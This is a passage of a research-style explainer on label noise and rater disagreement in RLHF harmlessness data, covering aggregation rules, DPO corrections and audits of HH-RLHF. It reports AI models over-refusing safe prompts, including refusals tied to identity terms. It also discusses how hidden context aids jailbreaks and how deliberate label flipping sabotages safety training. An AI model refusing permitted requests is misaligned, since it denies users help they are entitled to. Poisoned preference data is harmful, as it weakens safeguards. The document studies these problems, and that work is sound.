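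*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants on such choices, and it provides the nearest thing to a measurement of label noise. Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 of the crowdworkers' comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.26. If both groups had the same idea of the right answer and made random errors equally often, each would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time to produce this agreement rate (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63).

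Most of these comparisons probably weren't about harm, though. The data behind the sample held 96,000 choices of the more helpful reply and 44,000 of the more harmful one, and Bai and colleagues don't give separate agreement figures. They also suspected that the sample was a poor one, since their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. On the other hand, they had already removed the most doubtful labels. Raters could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest setting. (They ignored the strength of the rest and counted each as one vote.)

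New raters match the old labels even less often. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people to choose between replies. Their choices matched the labels in HH-RLHF, the published version of Anthropic's data, only 56.1% of the time. But Wu asked which reply was better, so someone who valued a useful answer could contradict a harmlessness label without making a mistake.

Wu also tested whether raters would notice a wrongly recorded choice. On one trial in five, the page where participants justified their choice showed the reply they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants failed to object 91% of the time. Nine who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some had noticed it but not spoken up. Whether raters miss errors or just don't report them, asking them to explain their choices seems a poor way to catch errors.

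Individual raters also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that the typical annotator in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, gave scores at least 15 points apart to about a third of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Some of those prompts may have differed in ways that mattered, so a third probably overestimates the noise.

### What random errors do to the score

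Preference models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

For harmlessness, "A over B" means the rater finds A less harmful. Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 90% of raters would choose A, the ideal lead, or margin, is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20.

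Now suppose that raters misclick or stop paying attention, which reverses a random fraction *e* of their choices. If *p* is the share who would choose A on careful reflection, the data will show A winning with this probability:

observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, the observed probability is 0.74, and the errors roughly halve the learned margin, from 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. A is still ahead, and would be at any error rate below one half, because the observed probability then stays on the same side of 50% as *p*.

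Clear cases lose more of their margin than close ones:

| Raters who would choose A | Margin without errors | Share after 20% errors | Margin after 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

Even a unanimous preference can't produce a margin above log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. A reply that nearly everyone finds appalling therefore scores only a little lower than one that most people find dubious. This doesn't matter for rejection sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. RLHF also uses their size, so it would discourage the appalling reply only slightly more than the dubious one.

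The preference model also recovers the order only if there is enough data. Confirming a 56% majority takes nearly three times as many votes as confirming a 60% one. In Anthropic's data, a single attacker labelled each pair, so the model has to infer the majority preference from many similar pairs.

### A minority with a strong objection

Sincere disagreement and random error can produce the same data. Suppose that 70% of raters find reply A slightly better than reply B, a difference of +1 on some scale of welfare, while 30% find A gravely harmful, a difference of −10. On average A is worse by 2.3 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3). But raters choose A 70% of the time, so its fitted score is higher than B's by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The data would be the same if all the raters slightly preferred A but chose B by mistake 30% of the time.

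Hiring more raters would only make the 70% estimate more precise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank options by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, which is a small gain for most users and a serious loss for those who need the money.

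Training should not necessarily maximise average welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also assumes that one rater's −10 means the same as another's, which nobody can check from a pairwise choice.

Anthropic's rule of discarding the weakest preferences may have given some protection to minorities with strong preferences. If 70 raters slightly preferred A and 30 strongly objected to it, A would win a simple vote. But if 45 of the 70 had picked the weakest setting, their votes would be discarded and B would win 30 to 25. Bai and colleagues don't describe the rule as a protection for minorities, and it would work as one only if enough of the majority reported that their preference was weak.

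A laboratory that takes a majority vote before training loses the information that raters were divided, because a 70–30 split becomes 100–0. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied this effect in a hate-speech classifier trained on the majority label of three annotators. It classified about 80% of unanimous posts correctly and 58% of disputed ones. When it misclassified posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 0.71. Some of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, since the "correct" label for a disputed post usually came from a 2–1 vote. The researchers didn't test preference models, and they offer the parallel with RLHF only as a hypothesis.

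### Training as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. It could be who the rater is, or how they read the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating another reply:

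BC(A) = the average of P(A over B) across the other replies B

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of replies, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score. Under those assumptions, random errors preserve the whole ranking as well as the order of each pair, because they turn every Borda count BC into e + (1 − 2e)BC.

The rule has some odd consequences. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a national stereotype, and the possible replies are a mild joke, a polite refusal and garbled text. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the joke first, the refusal second and the garbled text last. The other 40 rank the refusal first and the joke last, below even the garbled text.

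| Reply | Beats the joke | Beats the refusal | Beats the garbled text | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Garbled text | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the joke to each of the alternatives, but the refusal gets the highest score. Without the garbled text in the comparisons, the joke scores highest. The scores of two coherent replies can therefore depend on how often the models being compared produce garbled text. The rule helps the minority here, so the 70–30 example doesn't show that preference training always sides with the majority.

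*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose the reply that beats every other one head to head. Another weakness is that raters can get the reply they prefer by lying about their rankings. If the 60 raters claimed to find the refusal worse than garbled text, the refusal's count would fall to 40% and the joke they prefer would win.

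Red-team data doesn't exactly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. An attacker compares only the two replies on the screen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has endless possible replies and changes as the data comes in. The theorem is probably best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the model.

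### The link to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and hidden context may be one reason jailbreaks work. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three preference models on HH-RLHF, then used each to score pairs of replies to known jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the model trained only on harmlessness choices for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%.

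The harmlessness-only model can't simply replace the others, because it picked the more helpful of two replies only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. In the combined data, some raters had favored helpful replies and others cautious ones, with no label showing which question each rater had answered, so a harmful reply could still score higher overall if it was helpful enough.

This experiment mixed answers to two different questions, not judgments from two groups with different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that raters who silently interpret one instruction in different ways would have a similar effect, but they didn't test this. They also measured which reply the preference model scored higher, not whether an assistant trained on those scores would fall for the attack. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models handle mixed data better. That may be because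 most requests make it obvious whether they call for help or caution, and a jailbreak works by making it less obvious.

Some evidence suggests that hidden context matters more for harm than for helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number, and estimated how much of the variation the text explained. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness choices, 77% for the harmlessness choices and 53% for the two combined. A second version gave lower figures in the same order.

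### Learning to evade

Random errors partly cancel out when there are many labels, but a habit that most raters share does not. At one stage, Anthropic's assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well in a red-team conversation, and a model can learn to give it just by recognising harmful requests.

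The way they collected the choices made this worse, because the more harmful reply became the next turn of the conversation. Conversations therefore tended to deteriorate, and the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply to a hostile user looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they call acting as a "hostage negotiator". In early trials that asked for the less harmful reply instead, people who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused and picked the wrong one.

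In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies labelled less harmful, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

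These findings don't show that the attackers chose wrongly. Nonsense is less harmful than abuse, and when both replies are harmful, the attacker still has to choose one. The percentages also depend on individual judgment, because only one auditor read each reply. The problem arises when developers treat "less harmful than the other one" as "good". Many of them, including Chehbouni and colleagues in their own experiments, first train a model to imitate the winning replies, even those that won only because the alternative was worse.

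Chehbouni and colleagues then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly, without a separate preference model, to make winning replies more likely relative to losing ones. They used three older models with little or no earlier safety training, so that any change would come from the dataset. Afterwards they tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that only sound dangerous.

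| Model | Safe prompts refused after helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused after all data | Unsafe prompts refused after helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused after all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of the responses counted as refusals probably expressed confusion instead. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the retrained GPT-2 had picked up lines like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness data alone.

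### Mentions of a group

Over-refusal also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues substituted 50 identity terms into each of XSTest's prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those with "hispanic", but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% with "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team half of HH-RLHF, where attackers used them to provoke abuse, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful half. A model can learn from this to treat mentions of certain groups as signs of danger, even if every label is correct.

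To test that explanation, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms and trained the models again. GPT-2's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, and OPT's from 26.0% to 21.4%, but Pythia's rose slightly. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from having less harmlessness data. Still, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the identity terms, as the explanation predicts.

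*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal in newer models to the same kind of association. Harmful requests in the training data contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse other requests that contain them. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data still left strong over-refusal. Adding harmless requests built around the trigger phrases worked much better, which is good evidence that the phrases were responsible. These models learned from example answers, not pairwise choices, so the problem isn't limited to preference training.

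Developers have since become better at controlling over-refusal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, attributes early over-refusal to both the training and the developers' guidelines for selecting data, and notes that it has become less prominent. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a way to build safety preference pairs without relying on attackers' choices. It ranks a safe reply above an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a normal reply above a deliberately generated refusal when the prompt is safe. A safety classifier checks the replies, so any systematic error it makes would carry over into the labels, whereas a crowd of raters might have disagreed about those replies.

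### What counts as a wrong label

Two recent audits differ widely on how bad the data is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, software that looks for suspicious labels, on several datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 1.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge each reply as safe or unsafe. The model rated 82.2% of the winning replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. In the part of HH-RLHF that the paper used, it rated 87.2% of the losing replies as safe.

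The 1.4% and 82.2% figures for PKU-SafeRLHF can both be right, because labels can be consistent without meaning what a developer assumes. Kumar and colleagues explain that the winning reply in that dataset is only the safer of the two. They call the labels "effectively inverted", which is too strong, because the labels still favour the safer reply, even though that reply may be unsafe. The HH-RLHF figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost three quarters of that dataset consists of helpfulness comparisons. The losing answer to a cooking question, for example, is usually just less helpful.

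Pan and colleagues' 39% needs similar care. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of comparisons in its training set, so they seem to have treated each reply as a separate item labelled good or bad. A bad reply preferred to a worse one would then look mislabelled, although the attacker had made no mistake. They also list "subjective bias" as a source of noise, so some of the 39% may be sincere disagreement.

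### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers can measure the damage more directly by reversing some labels on purpose and training on the altered data. Only some of these experiments concern harmlessness. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reversed labels in PKU-SafeRLHF for *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, and *SAFER* (2025) describes reversing labels on the pairs most relevant to safety. Wu's experiment used HH-RLHF without separating harmlessness from helpfulness, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also used general preference data. An earlier experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used summaries and the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data.

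| Work | What the choices were about | Share of labels reversed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness | 10%, 20% and 40% | Safety win rate of standard DPO fell markedly |
| *SAFER* | Pairs relevant to safety | 0.5% to 5% | Preference models judged safety much worse, but ordinary chat about as well as before |
| Wu | General preferences | Up to 50% | Average margin halved at 16% in a small model and 33% in a larger one |
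| *When Human Preferences Flip* | General preferences | Increasing shares | Accuracy fell sharply, most of all for DPO and a similar method |
| Gao and colleagues | Summaries and helpfulness | 5% to 50% | Each extra 10 points of noise cost under 10 points of win rate below 30% noise, but 20 to 30 points above 40% |

Yang and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the original labels were already noisy. Before they reversed any labels, two existing methods designed for noisy labels, rDPO and Dr.DPO, had higher safety win rates than standard DPO on all four models tested. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, an automated judge rated 11.3% of replies unsafe after DPO and 2.4% after Dr.DPO. However, a third such method, cDPO, had a lower win rate than DPO on three of the four models, and the other two may do better simply by pushing a model harder towards refusing.

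Pan and colleagues trained assistants with RLHF after corrupting the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. On the HarmBench attacks, Qwen2.5-7B got a safety score of 0.727 with ordinary training and 0.745 when the preference model was trained to ignore suspicious labels. For LLaMA2-7B, the scores were 0.953 and 0.965. These differences are small, but the total effect of the noise could be larger, since a filter won't find every reversed label.

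Wu's results show why a developer might not notice the problem. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of test pairs that the preference model ordered correctly, by only 0.9 points. Random errors shrink the margin but mostly preserve the order, and accuracy depends only on the order. By the formula above, the margin should halve at an error rate between 8%, for pairs on which 99% of raters agree, and 25%, for the closest calls. The small model's margin halved at 16%, within this range. The larger model's halved at 33%, outside the range, but the formula describes an ideal model with unlimited data.

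Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then selected the reply each preference model scored highest. When half of a model's training labels were wrong, the selected replies were no better than random picks. Yet the model's scores for them kept rising as the number of replies to choose from grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Its scores also tracked reply length more closely than those of a model trained on the original labels.

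Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many. Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal, and then tried the 30% with the largest margins, which left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since errors concentrated on close calls did no more damage in their experiment than errors scattered at random. But their close calls were still right more often than wrong, so enough labels would reveal the better reply. Wu reversed every label in the group, which is a consistent mistake and not noise. (This doesn't explain why equally consistent mistakes about the clearest pairs did so little harm.)

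Reversing labels can even help. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model contradicted. The assistant beat its pre-DPO version in 51.0% of comparisons after DPO on the original labels, and in 55.7% after DPO on the altered labels. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible for helpfulness. For harmlessness, though, a label that contradicts the general pattern may come from a rater who noticed something the others missed, and reversing it would also make the data more consistent and easier to learn from.

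The smallest shares of reversed labels in the table come from *SAFER*, where the reversals were deliberate sabotage. But a single rater could supply that large a share of a dataset. At one point about 20 crowdworkers accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's data, or 4% each on average. A prolific worker who consistently misread the question would probably do less harm than a saboteur who picks the most sensitive pairs, but more than the same number of random errors would, because the worker's errors would all be in the same direction.

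## Should training data drop, correct or keep disagreement?

Laboratories usually apply a rule to turn several ratings of the same response into training data, and that rule determines what happens to dissenting ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes majority voting as the standard practice and blames it for silencing minority views on subjects such as toxicity. The alternatives range from discarding every disputed item to modelling each rater separately.

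### One response under eight rules

Suppose five raters score the badger letter from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and give it 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5.

| Rule | What the training data records | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only unanimous items | Nothing, because the letter is dropped | Disputed items teach the model nothing reliable |
| Majority vote | 1 or 5, which tie | The most common rating is right |
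| Average | 2.8, rounded to 3 | Everyone is measuring the same thing, and errors cancel |
| One random rater | 1 (40% of the time), 2 (20%) or 5 (40%) | Any rater will do |
| Weight raters by reliability | 2.25 | Raters who usually agree with others are more accurate |
| Correct for 20% errors | 33% "harmful" instead of 40% | Errors are random, and their rate is known |
| Record the spread | 40% for 1, 20% for 2, 40% for 5 | The split itself is worth learning |
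| Model each rater | Each rating, with the rater's identity | People differ consistently enough to predict |

In the reliability figure, ratings from the two raters who gave a 5 count half, on the assumption that these raters often disagree with everyone else. The error correction first converts the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and above as harmful.

Majority voting gives no answer here without a way to break the tie. If the laboratory converts the ratings to yes or no before voting, the letter is harmless by three votes to two. Small panels tie often. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on about half the comparisons, so their "majority" label for those depended on a tie-breaking convention. Depending on the convention, the crowd's and experts' majority labels differed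 on 2.5% to 29.8% of the comparisons.

The average also hides the disagreement. Nobody gave the letter a 3, and five raters who all found it mildly troubling would have produced the same average.

The usual way to weight raters by reliability is the Dawid–Skene method. It starts from provisional labels, estimates how often each rater departs from them, and recalculates the labels with more weight for the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. This catches raters who click at random, but it also discounts sincere objections to things that most people accept. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compares reliability weighting with majority voting on ConvAbuse, a dataset about abuse in conversations with chatbots, and reports identical rankings of the systems. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the comparison ranked only two systems and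 raters were unanimous about 78.4% of the responses.

Keeping all five ratings preserves the disagreement only if the model can represent it. Given five copies of the letter, each with one of the ratings, a model that predicts the probability of each rating will learn to predict 40% for a 1, 20% for a 2 and 40% for a 5. A model that predicts a single number and is trained with squared error will learn to predict 2.8, the same as if it had been trained on the average rating.

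### An experiment with five of the rules

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how such rules affect a trained assistant. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses on toxicity and four other qualities. The 1,761 prompt-response pairs all concerned gender. Some prompts came from Anthropic's red-team conversations. An "uncensored" model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

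Each pair had 3.1 raters on average, and raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. Even a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement, so this doesn't mean that raters usually held opposite views.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers pooled the changes across all seven. The label counts in the table follow from the dataset's size and disagreement rate.

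| Ratings used | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All, kept separate | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average for each pair | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous pairs only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives.

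They also compared rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers derived the ratings for the shorter scales by merging points on the original scale, and for the two-point version they discarded every "neutral" rating. Some of the difference may therefore come from having fewer labels.

### Why did the rules give different results?

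The result for unanimous pairs could largely reflect a shortage of training data. Keeping every rating supplies about three times as many labels as majority voting and about twenty times as many as requiring unanimity. Ali and colleagues gave each demographic group an equal number of ratings when they compared groups, but they report no such adjustment for the five rules.

The number of labels can't fully explain the results. Averaging leaves only one label per pair, as majority voting does, but it did much better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping all the ratings.

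But the result for averaging is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own explanation. Averaging removes the disagreement from the data, so it should have done badly if preserving disagreement were what mattered. The assistants also had no way to represent a split among raters, because they could only become more or less likely to write a given reply.

A simpler explanation is that the two best rules use the information in every rating. Averaging three ratings partly cancels their random errors, which remain in full when only one rater's label is used. Majority voting should also reduce errors, but with two or three raters and five possible scores, there is often no majority. Two raters who disagree always tie. Three raters picking scores at random would all differ 48% of the time, and although real raters agree more than that, there must have been many ties. Ali and colleagues broke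 them at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater.

This explanation could hold even if minority views didn't differ from majority views in any useful way. A fairer test would give each rule the same number of ratings and enough raters per response to produce real majorities. It would also check whether the trained models improved on the kinds of responses that only a minority of raters objected to.

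The toxicity score limits what the experiment can show. The score came from one language model applying a single standard of toxicity, although the experiment was about how people's standards differ. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, a rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. An assistant could also get a low toxicity score by refusing everything. The researchers chose models with little or no safety training, so a laboratory starting from an assistant with ordinary safeguards might see smaller differences.

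### Training on one group's ratings

The automated scorer matters even more for comparing demographic groups. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. For the political and racial comparisons, they used ratings of emotional awareness, or how well a response recognises and considers the user's feelings.

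| Ratings compared | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but none of these models differed significantly on the quality they hadn't been trained on. In this experiment, the rule for combining ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. The toxicity gap between women's and men's ratings was less than half the gap between keeping all ratings and majority voting (0.084).

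GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard, so the table doesn't show that White participants' ratings teach a model more of it. Black participants had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants had, so the two groups may have meant different things by it. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could have learned their standard well and lost points for not matching GPT-4o-mini's. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' ratings of related qualities were closest to those of White annotators, which makes this more plausible. Asking Black and White participants to rate the trained models' replies would settle the question.

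### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

The closest study to a repeat with equal-sized datasets is *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026), which concerns sexism in social media posts rather than chatbots' replies. Six people each labelled every post "sexist" or "not sexist". The researchers turned every post into a preference pair that favoured the majority's label over the opposite one, then trained GPT-4o on different selections of pairs. The results are F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

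| Training pairs | Number of pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| Posts that split raters 3–3 | 665 | 0.653 |
| Unanimous posts | 554 | 0.800 |
| Unanimous posts | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Random selection | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All posts | 5,536 | 0.821 |

GPT-4o did as well when trained on the 1,661 posts that raters labeled unanimously as when trained on all 5,536. But in five comparisons across three models and two datasets, the researchers found no significant difference between high-agreement selections and random selections of the same size. The smaller set was enough because the task needed less data than the researchers had, so the result is not a strong case for filtering by agreement.

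Filtering could lower scores when data was scarcer. With 554 pairs, a small Llama model scored 0.512 after training on unanimous posts and 0.543 after training on a random selection. A small Qwen model showed almost no difference. The penalty for Llama disappeared when the selection had the same mixture of easy and disputed posts as the full dataset. Unanimous posts are probably the obvious ones, so training only on them gives a model few borderline examples.

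These results help explain the unanimous-only figure in the toxicity experiment, since about 260 obvious cases would be a small and unrepresentative training set. They are weaker evidence about the value of minority opinions, because the test on these posts counted the majority's label as correct, and a model that had learned the minority's view would have lost points. The poor result for the 3–3 splits isn't evidence against training on disputed items either, because those posts had no majority and the label chosen for them was arbitrary.

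*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports mixed results from filtering. Its method keeps only feedback on which several evaluators agree with high confidence. This shortened training, but it made the replies slightly less varied and didn't improve the stronger starting model on a general chat test.

Disagreement seems to be more useful for deciding when a model should leave a case to a person. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues gave each post a reliability score that combined the raters' agreement with the model's own confidence. When their main GPT-4o version answered only the half of the posts with the highest scores, its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 96.2%. However, a working system wouldn't have six people's votes on a new post, and when the score used agreement predicted from the text instead, accuracy was 88.7%. A GPT-4o model trained on the labels in the ordinary way reached 95.1% using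 only its own confidence to select posts, so collecting the raters' votes may not be worth the cost even for this purpose.

### Correcting for a known share of errors

A laboratory that regards disagreement as error can keep every label and adjust the training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a correction called rDPO for choices that have been reversed at random with probability ε:

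corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Suppose that A is the right choice. On average, the recorded choice is A in 80% of records and B in 20%, so the loss for A has a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the loss for B has a weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The average loss is therefore the same as it would be with correct labels.

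An older correction, conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice + ε × loss for the opposite choice

cDPO protects the model against overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the label errors. When random errors in 20% of the labels cut the margin between two replies' scores from 2.20 to 1.05, rDPO restores it to 2.20, while cDPO shrinks it further, to 0.59. This difference may partly explain why rDPO improved on ordinary DPO in Yang and colleagues' safety experiments but cDPO mostly did not.

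The cancellation works only on average. As ε approaches 0.5, the divisor approaches zero and the effect of each label grows very large. At 0.4, the two weights are already 3 and −2, so the laboratory needs far more data to get a stable result.

Someone also has to choose ε, the assumed error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time, which would imply an ε of about 0.25, but only if every disagreement was an error. Choosing too high a value can make results worse. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), three methods did worse because they assumed a positive error rate, with relative errors of 0.250, 0.311 and 0.722.

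Those simulations also show that corrections can achieve little when errors are truly random. Under their assumptions, ordinary DPO already learns the right direction on average, and the corrections improve only the scale of the scores. A better scale could help RLHF but not rejection sampling, which ignores it.

The larger problem is that the formula treats sincere minority judgments as mistakes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer reply A and 30% have a serious objection to it. If the laboratory sets ε to 0.3, the corrected share for A is (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 100%, as if every rater had preferred it.

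*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the error rate vary across examples, which is more realistic than a constant rate because raters make more mistakes on hard cases. But people's values are also likely to differ on hard cases, and a recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake or has different values.

### Predicting the spread

A model that predicts a distribution of ratings can still represent disagreement among raters after training. Suppose a second version of the villain's letter gets a 3 from all five raters. Its average of 3 is slightly worse than the original's 2.8, so a system that uses only averages would choose the original. A system that also used the spread could choose the second version, because 40% of raters gave the original a 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference models allow this kind of caution. But they infer the spread from pairwise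 choices, so they may not distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are inconsistent.

Training a model to predict the spread of raters' labels doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of their hate-speech classifier: one on the majority label, one on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters, with those outputs averaged at the end.

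| Training labels | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence when wrong about "hateful" or "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Separate raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

The researchers conclude that no change in training can fix unreliable labels, and that annotators should use a graduated scale of harm instead. Their accuracy test could hardly have shown otherwise, because it counted the majority's label as correct and gave a model no credit for predicting a split. The drop in confidence is more meaningful, because a system could use low confidence to refer disputed posts to a person.

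Some apparent disagreement comes from making raters choose a single best response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three participants judged the same three responses to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of them accepted two or more of the same responses. Picking a single winner for those prompts would discard other responses they had also accepted.

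But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support, so the 79% is not evidence of a hidden consensus. It does show that raters often accept several responses when they can, which a pairwise choice would not reveal. For red-team data, a laboratory could let raters mark both replies as acceptable, or both as harmful, before asking which is worse.

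### Modelling raters and groups

A model can predict each rater's judgment instead of the spread of judgments. In an existing method called jury learning, a laboratory trains such a model and then chooses which raters' predicted judgments will decide a case. For the badger letter, for instance, it could choose a jury of older people, then change the jury later without collecting new ratings.

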